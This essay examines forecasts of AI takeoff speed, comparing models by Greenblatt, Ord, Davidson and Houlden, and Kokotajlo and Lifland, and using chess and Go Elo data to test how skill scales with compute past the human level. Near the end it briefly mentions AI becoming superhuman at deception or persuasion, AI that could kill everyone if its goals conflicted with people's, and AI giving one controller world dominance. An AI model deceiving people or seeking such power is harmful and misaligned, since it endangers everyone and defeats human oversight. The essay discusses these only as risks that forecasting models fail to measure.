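A common objection to forecasts like Greenblatt's is that AI improves very little with each increase in compute. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this case in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In OpenAI's 2020 scaling experiments, the compute required rose as the 20th power of accuracy, defined as one divided by a standard measure of a language model's error. Halving the error therefore took about a million (2^20) times as much compute. OpenAI's charts for o1 look similar, with steady gains on the AIME math exam for each multiplication of compute. Ord points out that in most fields, people would take needing so many more resources as a sign that an approach was failing.

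This is a good argument against treating a millionfold increase in effective compute as a millionfold increase in ability, but Greenblatt doesn't do that. His conversion already assumes that the compute needed grows exponentially with ability. At 1.2 SDs per OOM, each additional SD takes 6.8 times as much effective compute as the last. He and Ord could agree about the shape of the curve and still disagree about how much another SD would change the world. Ord grants that real-world effects may grow much faster than technical measures of quality. He also thinks AI might become able to improve itself and go through some rounds of improvement before it levels off.

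Ord's argument is a stronger objection to the number of OOMs Greenblatt expects. By Ord's account, better algorithms have been cutting the compute needed for a given result by a factor of about 3 each year, without making the curve any less steep. Greenblatt's forecast needs a millionfold cut in one year. If software progress stalled partway, each further SD would take nearly seven times as much hardware, and two would take about 46 times as much, which is more than a company could build in a year. But Ord also thinks much better methods may exist, since people learn from far less data than current methods need. A method with a flatter curve would make Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM too low.

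### A millionfold gain

Davidson and Houlden borrow Greenblatt's conversion to illustrate six years of AI progress, which they equate with a millionfold increase in effective compute. They start with 30,000 AIs at the level of top human experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They end with 30 million superintelligent researchers, each thinking 120 times as fast as a person.

For skill, they use the rank version and assume that the median technical employee at a leading AI company is about the 1,000th-best in the world, so the step from median to best is 3 orders of magnitude in rank. Greenblatt's conversion gives 8 orders of magnitude, or 2.7 such steps. They conclude that each AI would be about three times as far above the top expert as the top expert is above the median one.

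The number of steps changes if we measure the same steps in SDs. In a field of 2 million, the 1,000th-best person is 1.6 SDs below the best, so the 7.2 SDs in the SD version make 4.5 steps. The 8 OOMs of rank, starting from the best human, amount to about 2.9 SDs, or 1.8 steps. The same millionfold gain could therefore mean anything from 1.8 to 4.5 steps.

In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, 6 OOMs take 48 doublings of software, which help research as much as multiplying the number of copies by 3 × 10^14. A thousandfold increase in copies and a fourfold increase in speed account for a factor of several thousand. Extra skill would have to account for the remaining factor of tens of billions, so each of the 7.2 SDs would have to help as much as multiplying the number of researchers by about 30. At that rate, the best researcher at an AI company would be worth more than 200 median ones. Davidson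 and Houlden say only that they expect the best human researcher to be worth much more than 30 average ones.

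## A model that lets research skill rise past the human range

Greenblatt first forecasts how far software will improve, then works out skill. The forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have worked on two models in which skill helps set the pace of improvement. Both models include milestones beyond the automation of AI research and let research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, keep rising after AI passes the best human.

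### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, explain the speed of events in *AI 2027*, the scenario they helped write. They estimate how long an AI company would take to reach four milestones if it improved only its software and got no extra training compute:

- A superhuman coder does the work of the company's best coder 30 times as fast, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers.
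- A superhuman AI researcher matches the company's best researcher at the whole job, with the same advantages in speed and numbers.
- A superintelligent AI researcher is also more skilled than any human. Its lead over the company's best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one.
- An artificial superintelligence has a similar lead at every cognitive task, measured against a whole profession instead of one company's staff.

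A superhuman AI researcher can already do every research task, so the automated share of AI research would be 100 percent at each of the last three milestones.

Each milestone has a progress multiplier, which is the speed of software progress with AI's help divided by the speed without it. Kokotajlo and Lifland also estimate the human-only time for each step, which is how long the company's staff would need to reach the next milestone if AI did none of the research. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland gives the example of a step that would take three years of human-only work but takes three fifths of a year at a multiplier of 5.

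The forecast itself lets the multiplier rise exponentially during each step. If it rises from M₁ to M₂ at a steady rate over the work to be done, then:

calendar time = human-only time × (1/M₁ − 1/M₂) / ln(M₂/M₁)

The model's median estimate is that going from a superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence would take 95 years of human-only work. The multiplier rises from 250 to 2,000 during this step, so the formula gives 0.16 years, or about two months.

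| Step | Human-only years | Multiplier | Calendar years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 0.4 |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 0.3 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 |

The last two results match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. For the first step the simulation gives 0.3 years instead of 0.4, because it includes a 15 percent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher.

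The 95-year estimate has an 80 percent interval of 2.4 to 1,000,000 years. At the multipliers in the table, 2.4 years of work would take a day and a half, and a million years of work would take about 1,700 years. This long tail also lengthens the whole climb, which has a median of about a year even though the separate median times add up to about nine months. The 80 percent interval for the arrival of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100.

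### Where the human-only years come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that each equal step in skill requires the same proportional increase in cumulative research. They suppose that AI matches the company's median researcher after about 10 years' worth of research at the 2025 pace, and its best researcher after another 5. The step from median to best therefore requires cumulative research to grow by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years' worth to 15.

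The lead of a superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, from 15 to about 34, which takes 19 years. They put superintelligence another one and a half such jumps away, partly because it has to be good at everything, not just AI research. That means three more factors of 1.5, which bring the total to about 114 and take 80 more years. Their simulation, which draws the inputs at random, gives a median of 95.

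Changing only the time it takes to get from the median researcher to the best one shows why the interval is so wide:

| Human-only years from median to best researcher | Years to superintelligent AI researcher | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| 5 | 19 | 80 |
| 25 | 394 | 18,000 |

The 1 and the 25 are the ends of Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80 percent interval for that step. They think the top of the range for the last step is probably too high, but they consider it conceivable that software progress would slow dramatically before superintelligence if training compute stayed fixed. They also asked professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch about the step from superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher. Three of them gave a combined median of one year, about three times the simulation's median.

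### Where the multipliers come from

The multipliers above the human range come from a survey of eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all friends of Kokotajlo and Lifland. Respondents estimated how much faster research would go if everyone at the company were as good as the best person there rather than the median person. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 coming from research taste.

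A superintelligent AI researcher is two such gaps above the best human. Each gap contributes a factor of 3.25, so two gaps raise the multiplier about tenfold, from 25 to 250. For superintelligence, the same reasoning would give another factor of about 18, but Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this to 8 to allow for diminishing returns, which gives a multiplier of 2,000.

The starting value of 25 is also uncertain. The modelers first listed the ways a superhuman AI researcher would help and multiplied the effects together, but they rejected the result, 417, as too high. Two survey-based methods gave 26 and 24. These agree partly because both include the same guess, a factor of 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best researcher.

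Kokotajlo and Lifland think there is plenty of room above 2,000. They expect the best possible AI to be at least 1,000 times better than top humans at choosing experiments. They argue that skill varies widely even among researchers at leading companies and shows no sign of levelling off near the top, so it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit. This is a good reason to expect some room above the human range, but it doesn't support any particular number.

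Research skill beyond the human range matters because output in economists' models is limited by weak links, the tasks that remain slow when others speed up. If coding takes up half of researchers' time and AI does nothing to speed it up, faster work on everything else can at most double the pace of research. But if AI also chooses experiments that are ten times as valuable, each hour of coding contributes ten times as much, so progress can more than double even though coding is no faster.

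The multiplier has its own problem above the human range. It compares AI's pace with that of unaided people, so it is infinite for discoveries people would never have made. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge this and aren't sure how to handle it. In their scenario the multiplier reaches 1,000,000 by 2035, and they suggest interpreting this as a rough average over fields where AI is 1,000 times faster, fields where it is much faster than that, and fields where people would never make the same discoveries.

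A high multiplier doesn't guarantee fast progress either. On AXRP, Lifland points out that an AI could speed up today's research a millionfold yet make very little progress once software was close to its limits. The takeoff forecast allows for this, because the number of years humans alone would need increases as research gets harder. The separate forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive originally assumed that an AI that doubled the pace of research would keep software improving twice as fast indefinitely, an error that Lifland says has since been corrected.

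### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced both AI 2027 forecasts that December. It simulates research as a loop:

1. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its research taste is.
2. Coding labour and compute for experiments combine to determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research effort equals the number of experiments multiplied by taste.
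4. Research effort improves software efficiency, which raises effective compute.

Coding still has an automated share, which follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at 105 percent by default. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100, people would always be better than AI at some important coding tasks, which the AI Futures Project considers unrealistic. The extra five points make the curve cross 100 percent at a definite level of effective compute, and they don't represent superhuman coding. More effective compute also makes AI more efficient at tasks it can already do, but the benefit runs out when the company lacks the compute to test everything its coders produce. Lifland recalls that even unlimited coding labour speeds up research only about 15-fold in the model.

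Taste has no such cutoff and can rise past the level of the best human, though it eventually approaches a higher limit. An AI with five times the taste gets five times as much from the same experiments, even if no human could match it.

The milestones are also slightly different:

- An automated coder can replace the company's entire coding staff.
- A superhuman AI researcher can replace all of its researchers and has the taste of the best one, but no longer has to be 30 times as fast.
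- A superintelligent AI researcher has twice the lead described earlier, now measured in SDs.
- A top-human-expert-dominating AI is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- A superintelligence leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks.

In SDs, the doubled lead means:

AI − best human = 2 × (best human − median human)

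In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, 3.1 SDs above the median, has 3.7 times the median researcher's taste. If that person is the company's best, a superintelligent AI researcher is 6.2 SDs higher, at 9.3 SDs above the median. Each additional 3.1 SDs multiplies taste by 3.7, so the AI's taste is about 51 times the median researcher's and 14 times the best researcher's. Like Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project uses imaginary extra Earths to define skill at this level.

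The "median professional" used to define superintelligence is also hypothetical. The project defines this person as the median of everyone who took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, if they had all trained for the job. Otherwise, the standard for superintelligence would be different for a profession with very selective entry than for one anybody can join.

### When better taste is enough

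Lifland expects that a very fast takeoff would come mostly from improvements in research taste. In the model, m is how many orders of magnitude (OOMs) of research taste AI gains for each OOM of effective compute, and β is how many OOMs of cumulative research it takes to improve software efficiency by one OOM. If m is greater than β, better taste alone keeps speeding up progress, because each software improvement adds more to research than the next improvement requires.

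The ratio m/β plays the same role as r, the returns to software research in Davidson and Houlden's model. The time for each successive doubling of research speed is:

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(β/m − 1)

The AI Futures Project sets β/m to 0.315/0.248 in its median case, which suggests that β is 0.315 and m is 0.248. Each doubling then takes about 20 percent longer than the one before. If β were 0.17 and m stayed the same, each doubling would take about 20 percent less time than the one before. The table compares the two cases, assuming for illustration that the first doubling takes six months and leaving out the upper limit on taste.

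| Doubling of research speed | β = 0.315 (months) | β = 0.17 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 2nd | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| 3rd | 8.7 | 3.9 |
| 4th | 10.5 | 3.1 |
| 5th | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| Total for 5 | 45 | 20 |
| Total for 10 | 160 | 27 |

Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold speed-up, take more than 13 years in one case and just over two in the other. Nobody has measured β or m well enough to say which case is more realistic.

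In Lifland's simulations, m is greater than β 38 percent of the time. In 17 percent of the simulations, the acceleration is at least as strong as in AI 2027, where each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the last. The median values give an r of 0.79, so progress slows down in Lifland's median case, whereas it speeds up at first in Davidson and Houlden's, which has an r of 1.2.

This is a large change for Lifland. In *Takeoff Forecast*, he and Kokotajlo calculated an r of about 4 from their median assumptions. They argued that Davidson's method underestimates r because it mostly measures how little compute new algorithms need to match old systems, even though old algorithms might never match new systems with any amount of compute. The AI Futures Project attributes most of the later drop to a new estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves.

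### Orders of magnitude between milestones

We can also use m to estimate how much effective compute separates the research milestones. If m is 0.248, one OOM of effective compute multiplies taste by 10^0.248, or about 1.8, which is equivalent to about 1.35 SDs and close to Greenblatt's 1.2. Going from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's therefore takes 2.3 OOMs, and going from there to a superintelligent AI researcher takes another 4.6.

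| OOMs after matching the best researcher | SDs above the best researcher | Taste compared with the best researcher |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.8× |
| 2 | 2.7 | 3.1× |
| 3 | 4.1 | 5.5× |
| 4 | 5.4 | 10× |
| 5 | 6.8 | 17× |
| 6 | 8.1 | 31× |

On these figures, a millionfold increase in effective compute makes AI about 31 times better than the best human at getting progress out of experiments. The 1,000-fold advantage that Kokotajlo and Lifland consider possible would take an increase of 12 orders of magnitude. Both gains would take more compute if taste improved more slowly as it neared its limit, rather than at the constant rate used here.

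Davidson and Houlden's median run gains 4.4 orders of magnitude in the first year after AI takes over the research. By this conversion, the run would end that year just short of a superintelligent AI researcher.

The same method can't reliably estimate the distance to superintelligence. The simulation tracks coding and research taste, and the AI Futures Project calls its translation from research ability to general ability very rough. *Takeoff Forecast* put the extra distance from superintelligence at AI research to superintelligence at everything at about half a jump, which was a guess. The model's claims about law, medicine or persuasion assume that those skills rise past the human range along with research skill.

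### How long the model takes

With Lifland's settings, the median run takes five years to get from an automated coder to superintelligence. This fits the AI Futures Project's reported probabilities of 26 percent for less than one year and 43 percent for less than three. Many runs without an acceleration from taste still reach superintelligence fairly quickly, because training compute keeps growing and AI keeps getting better at coding.

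The project also reports a 38 percent chance that takeoff is as fast as the median in AI 2027. This estimate covers the whole period from superhuman coder to superintelligence and includes the effects of more compute and better coding. It is unrelated to the 38 percent of runs in which m is greater than β.

Both forecasters expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's median is about two years, and Kokotajlo's is about one and a half. Lifland raises the chance of a takeoff in less than three years from 43 to 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. He also thinks a company with an enormous supply of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments. These adjustments are reasonable, but they are based on his judgment, not on new evidence about taste. He remains very uncertain, and told AXRP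 that his 80th percentile is about ten years.

Kokotajlo called the model the best available but trusted it less on takeoff speed than on when AI will automate coding. He thought disputes about how to model takeoff mattered more than evidence about particular parameters. He expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge during 2026.

### Revisions and alternatives in 2026

The forecasters have since moved their estimates for the start of takeoff earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moves from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moves by a similar amount. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shorten their timelines slightly again. The original model relied on the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, and they now add evidence from AI companies' revenue and from how much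 AI speeds up those companies' coders.

These revisions to when AI automates coding also affect the takeoff that follows in the model. Of the simulations where the superhuman coder arrives in 2027, 35 percent accelerate more strongly than AI 2027 does, about twice the overall share. If AI needs little extra compute to master coding, it probably also needs little to improve its research taste. Kokotajlo isn't sure that earlier automation means a faster takeoff. He suggests that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, because companies would have far more computing power by then.

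METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) shows how much software growth a model can produce without superhuman taste. It has 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and AI never automates all of AI research. People remain the bottleneck, so automation multiplies research labour only by the minimum factor from Davidson's toy economy, which is 100 at an automated share of 99 percent and 1,000 at 99.9 percent. In most runs, software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035, a gain of 3 to 7 OOMs. METR uses this model to estimate when AI research becomes almost fully automated, not what happens afterwards, and notes that superhuman taste could make takeoff faster. Still, a forecast of several OOMs doesn't depend on AI being better than people at research. Taste matters more for how fast those OOMs arrive, and for whether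 they make AI better at research or only let it do more.

A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* argues that limits on working in parallel could delay a singularity even after AI automates research. Better research taste would avoid part of this problem because it improves each experiment without adding researchers.

### How far the taste estimate extends

The rate at which taste improves with compute is therefore one of the model's most important inputs, and the forecasters estimate it entirely from the human range. They use surveys to estimate how much better the best researchers are than the median ones, and past AI progress in other areas to estimate how quickly AI moves from the median human to the best. The model then extends the same relationship upward, so an AI three times as far above the median as the best researcher has 3.7³, or about 50, times the median researcher's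 taste. Nobody knows whether a researcher 9 SDs above the median would have ideas 50 times as good.

The model's developers reply that steady growth is a good approximation around the human range, and that the limit on taste makes gains taper off further up. In their survey of 12 people, an extra standard deviation of taste seemed to be worth about as much between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top. The ratio was 1.01 if the answers described 1,000 researchers and 0.95 if they described 100.

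That is some evidence against a sharp slowdown just below the best human, but we can't infer much from it about the next 6 SDs, where the model places its superintelligent AI researcher. The limit doesn't resolve this either, because the forecasters have to guess where it lies and how early the gains start to shrink.

Lifland told AXRP that there was essentially no public research on how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable. He suggests testing how well AI can predict the results of experiments. The test would still work above the human range, because researchers could check the AI's predictions against the results even if no person could have made those predictions.

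## Chess and Go after machines passed the best players

Nobody has observed an AI researcher 6 SDs above the best human, but programs have played chess and Go far above the human level for years. The automated share of chess reached 100 percent in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Go reached 100 percent around 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1. The programs have kept getting stronger since then, and we can measure by how much because they play one another.

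### Elo ratings

The usual measure is the Elo rating, a number assigned to each player so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts their results. A win counts as 1 point, a draw as half a point and a loss as 0:

A's expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or about 91 percent. The player could reach that score by winning 91 games in 100 and losing 9, or by winning 82 and drawing 18.

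| Rating lead | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 99.9% |

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) explains the Elo formula as a lottery. Each player holds some tickets, and a random draw picks the winner. A 400-point lead means ten times as many tickets, and an 800-point lead means a hundred times as many. A player can hold any number of tickets but can't score more than 100 percent. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so engines have almost nothing left to gain in games against people, even if their ratings can keep rising over many more orders of magnitude of compute.

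Elo ratings also measure only relative strength. Adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating would not change the predicted result of any game, so ratings from two groups of players are comparable only if enough games connect the groups.

### How far past the champions

In July 2021, 24 years after Kasparov's defeat, the best chess engine was Stockfish 13, with a rating of 3,547. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares this with the highest rating any person has reached, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882 in 2014. The gap of 665 points implies that Stockfish would score about 98 percent against Carlsen at his peak.

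Stockfish has kept improving. In its developers' tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over version 15, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 gained up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44.

Independent rating lists give less consistent figures. *CEGT* (Schüle, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 3,612 in standard chess, while *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates it at 3,829 and 4,093 in two variants that shuffle the starting pieces. The CEGT figure is only 65 points above Stockfish 13's 2021 rating, although versions 16 to 18 alone supposedly gained up to 142 points. Engines on these lists play other engines, while Carlsen earned his rating against people, so the exact size of the machines' lead means little, though the lead is certainly large.

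Machines pulled ahead of the best players faster in Go than in chess. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (2017) gives a rating of 3,739 for the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol and 5,185 for its successor, AlphaGo Zero, about a year and a half later. Ke Jie, the best human player at the time, was rated about 3,700, according to the World Economic Forum (2017). Thompson and colleagues later rated Shin Jinseo 3,800. A player with that rating should score about one point in every 2,900 games against AlphaGo Zero.

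Nobody has played that many games to check, so ratings that far apart have to rely on games against players in between. DeepMind (2017) reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, but a program only 600 points stronger than its opponent would have about a 5 percent chance of doing the same. The AlphaGo Zero figure is from 2017, and today's best Go programs are probably stronger.

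### What a tenfold increase in compute buys

AlphaGo Zero and its more general successor, AlphaZero, learn by self-play. A neural network suggests moves, a search looks ahead from them, and the network then learns from the search's improved choices and the games' results. Researchers can repeat this with little compute on small games, where a solver can work out perfect play.

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021), Andy Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero models to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, and the networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots during training and rated them by having them play one another, with the rating of perfect play set at zero.

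On every board, play was close to random at first, then improved by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute, and levelled off at perfect play. During the rise, a player with twice its opponent's compute won roughly two thirds of the games. Perfect play took seven times as much compute with each step up in board size, and results from small boards accurately predicted those from larger ones.

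Jones also varied how far the models looked ahead during a game. Increasing training compute tenfold could make up for cutting the compute used during play by a factor of about 15, until there was almost no search left. The two kinds of compute are therefore close substitutes in Hex, and over a wider range than Davidson assumed for cognitive work.

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did similar experiments with Connect Four and Pentago, a game about getting five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. They trained each design six times and rated 1,326 Connect Four players and 714 Pentago players. In both games, playing strength (the number of lottery tickets) grew as the 0.55th power of training compute. Since a tenfold increase in tickets is worth 400 Elo points:

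gain in Elo = 400 × 0.55 × OOMs = 220 × OOMs

A thousandfold increase in training compute would therefore add 660 Elo points, about the same as Stockfish 13's lead over Carlsen. In Connect Four, the weakest player in the study was almost 1,200 points below perfect play, so there was room for less than two such gains. The largest networks came within 10 points of perfect play.

Thompson and colleagues compared chess and full-size Go programs from different decades. Chess programs gained 242 rating points for each tenfold increase in computing power, and Go programs gained 246. Computing power explained 88 percent of the variation in chess ratings but only 49 percent in Go ratings.

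| Game | Elo per OOM | Gain from 6 OOMs, if the rate held |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 1,320 |
| Chess | 242 | 1,452 |
| Go | 246 | 1,476 |
| Hex | 500 | 3,000 |

At the chess rate, a program with a millionth of the computing power would score about one point in 4,300 games against the same program with full computing power.

The chess and Go rates probably include some software progress, because algorithms improved as computers got faster. Thompson and colleagues cite a study concluding that a modern chess program would have matched Kasparov on a single 1994 PC, whereas Deep Blue needed a supercomputer that examined 200 million positions a second. Deep Blue's designers had expected a tenfold increase in speed alone to add about 200 rating points. Stockfish 17 could analyse games at least six times faster than version 14 at roughly the same quality, a software gain of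 about 0.8 orders of magnitude.

### When more compute stops helping

Programs can also stop improving well short of perfect play. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a program that levelled off roughly 400 points below the upper estimate for Stockfish 13, whether it searched 64 or 400 times per move. Further training seemed likely to add only tens of points. Closing the gap would probably require changing the training method, for example by using a much larger network or more varied practice games.

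Larger networks don't always help either. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, found that AlphaZero agents playing checkers and Oware, a game of moving seeds between pits, improved with network size up to a point and then got worse. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since others trained with different settings achieved higher ratings. In both games, many lines of play lead to the same few endings. The largest networks got better at these common late positions, which matter little, and worse at the early ones that decide the game.

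Smooth curves in the other games therefore depend partly on someone having found a training method that keeps working. A forecast in effective compute assumes that researchers or AIs will keep finding such methods.

### Greenblatt's estimates from Go

In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt uses AlphaGo Zero as evidence that AI skill could rise faster than his usual 1.2 SDs per OOM. Between hours 15 and 40 of training, one version's rating rose from 2,400, about that of the 1,000th-best human, to 4,000, somewhat above that of the best. He counts this as about 1.9 SDs. Training time grew by a factor of 2.7, or 0.43 OOMs, so the rate is about 4.5 SDs per OOM, though he settles on 2 to 4.

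Over the same stretch of training, the rate is about 3,750 Elo points per OOM, 15 times the rate for Go in the table above. Greenblatt gives several reasons to distrust such a steep curve. Training runs often end with smaller learning steps that produce a late jump in strength, and a network of the wrong size can make early progress look slow. He also suspects that the original AlphaGo took longer to pass through the human range. He thinks the rate might be closer to 1 SD per OOM without any search during play. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes a "stark gap" between AlphaGo's network alone and the network with search.

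The later part of AlphaGo Zero's training is more relevant to superhuman skill, and progress there was much slower. The strongest version reached a rating of 5,185 after 40 days, 1,185 points above what the earlier version had reached after 40 hours. It trained for 24 times as long, or 1.4 OOMs longer. On Greenblatt's figures, one SD is worth about 840 points (1,600/1.9), so the rating rose by 1.4 SDs, or about 1 SD per OOM. The 40-day version also used a bigger network, so the rate per OOM of compute was lower. This assumes that an SD is worth as many points above the human range as within it, which nobody can check. Even so, AlphaGo Zero's progress beyond the best human fits Greenblatt's main estimate of 1.2 better than it fits 2 to 4.

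Greenblatt also guesses that the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 FLOP would be 3 to 8 OOMs of effective compute past the point where programs first beat the champion. He expects such a program to beat the best player from a billion Earths. If each Earth had a million players, that player would be about 3.2 SDs above the real champion, or some 2,700 Elo points at 840 per SD. AlphaGo Zero's lead over Shin is about half that. To gain 2,700 points, a program would need about 3 OOMs at the roughly 860 points per OOM from the later part of AlphaGo Zero's training, but 11 OOMs at 246 points per OOM, which is above Greenblatt's range. The published ratings therefore aren't enough to tell whether he is right about Go.

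### Draws and perfect play

Top chess engines draw most of their games. Schröder's *Diary STC rating list* reports 27,000 games between a January 2026 version of Stockfish and other engines. Stockfish won 8,937, drew 16,705 and lost 1,358, a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. Some engine testers propose excluding draws. Stockfish won 87 percent of the remaining games, which corresponds to a lead of about 330 points.

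Draws can hide almost any amount of improvement in chess. If an engine drew 80 percent of its games against a perfect player and lost the rest, the perfect player would score 60 percent and be rated only 70 points higher, however much better its analysis was. Small rating gains between recent versions of Stockfish could therefore mean that progress is slowing, or that good engines have become very hard to beat. Go produces few draws, so it is better evidence about strength far above the human level. But a game without draws can still have a ceiling. Hex has no draws, and Jones's models stopped improving at it once they played perfectly.

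### How much AI research resembles a game

Some AI research, such as training a small model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, resembles a board game because it has a clear score that a computer can check and an AI can make thousands of attempts. David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo Zero, told reporters that its success showed that algorithms matter much more than computation, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. That fits forecasts in which software supplies most of the orders of magnitude of improvement. The same article suggests that self-taught AI could help in other fields that computers can simulate well, such as protein folding and particle physics.

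But AlphaGo Zero got much more feedback than a researcher does. It passed the human level after five million games of self-play in a couple of days, and each game ended in a clear win or loss. An experiment on a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks, and the result may not hold for larger models. If the supply of compute is fixed, an AI can't run five million such experiments, however good its ideas are.

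Self-play also provides an opponent of about equal strength, so practice never becomes too easy or too hard. AI can generate its own practice problems in mathematics and programming, but nothing similar exists for deciding which research direction will succeed in two years. Because the rules of Go are fixed, a program can calculate exactly what position each move would produce, whereas researchers usually have to run an experiment to find out what a new algorithm does. Jones's exchange rate between training and search depends on being able to look ahead without experiments, so it may be much worse in research.

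Elo is also limited as a guide to research because it measures the chance of beating an opponent, and a Go program needs only a slightly better position to win. A 400-point lead could come from finding marginally better moves or from understanding the game in a way no person does. Research output depends on how much better the ideas are, so even with an accurate forecast of 1,400 Elo points, we wouldn't know whether an AI would speed up research by a factor of two or a thousand.

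## Whether human tasks can measure superhuman ability

Task-based models have the opposite problem to Elo ratings. They measure useful work directly, but only the kinds of work that people already do.

### What a list of paid work leaves out

*Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, so work that no person could do has a weight of zero. The automated share also records only whether AI matches a professional. Once an AI drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, the full weight of contract drafting counts as automated, so drafting them far better than any lawyer doesn't raise the share further.

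Davidson's other measure, cognitive output, has no maximum, but he counts it in remote-worker equivalents, which only works if some number of workers could have done the job. Suppose each worker has a chance p of finding a certain proof within a year, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one of N workers finds it = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If p, each worker's chance of finding the proof, is one in a million, a million workers have a 63 percent chance of success and five million have a 99 percent chance. An AI that reliably finds the proof is then worth several million workers, a number the model can use. If p is zero, no number of workers is enough, and the AI's output in worker equivalents is infinite. Many real problems probably lie between these cases, because people who studied the same books tend to miss the same ideas. If there is a 90 percent chance that none of them can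 find the key idea, hiring more people can never raise the chance of success above 10 percent.

Effective compute has a similar problem, because it measures new algorithms by how much computation old ones would need to match them. *Takeoff speeds report* describes a comparison, commissioned by the researchers Paul Christiano and Carl Shulman, between the chess programs Fritz, from 1998, and Stockfish, from 2021. Stockfish could match Fritz's play with 100 to 500 times less computation (2 to 3 OOMs), but Fritz would have needed more than 10 OOMs of extra computation to match Stockfish's. The same software progress therefore counts as 2 to 3 OOMs if we measure it at Fritz's level of play, and more than 10 if we measure it at Stockfish's.

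Davidson lists this among his open questions and asks for a better framework for software that makes new capabilities possible. He adds that such a framework might contradict the assumption behind his compute scale, that 10^36 FLOP would have been enough to train AGI with 2020 algorithms.

### Davidson's own list

Davidson says his framework can estimate when AI could add $10 trillion a year to GDP or automate 30 percent of research and development. He acknowledges that it can't directly estimate when AI will have situational awareness (an understanding of what it is and of its circumstances), when it will be superhuman at persuasion or deception, or when it would kill everyone if its goals conflicted with ours.

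*Takeoff speeds report* gives other examples, including the point at which AI would give whoever controls it enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and the point at which it would convince more than 30 percent of world leaders that AI will be transformative. To forecast any of these, we would first have to translate it into something the model calculates, such as GDP growth or the number of AGIs.

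The items are missing for different reasons. Persuasion is on the task list, because salespeople, lawyers and campaigners are paid to persuade, but the model has no way to record how far AI exceeds them. Situational awareness isn't a job, so it has no weight of its own. Whether AI could kill everyone depends partly on how well people defend themselves, so even a perfect measure of AI's abilities wouldn't answer that question.

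Davidson's fixed list also leaves out the new tasks that AI will help to create. Even for existing tasks, he expects the share that AI can do to be hard to measure. He warns that measures like his, which come from a growth model, may not correspond to anything real.

### Open problems in mathematics

Unsolved math problems can test AI on work that no person has managed to do. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, many of them still unsolved. Some of the first open problems that AI solved were his, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), and his problems have become an informal measure of AI's mathematical ability.

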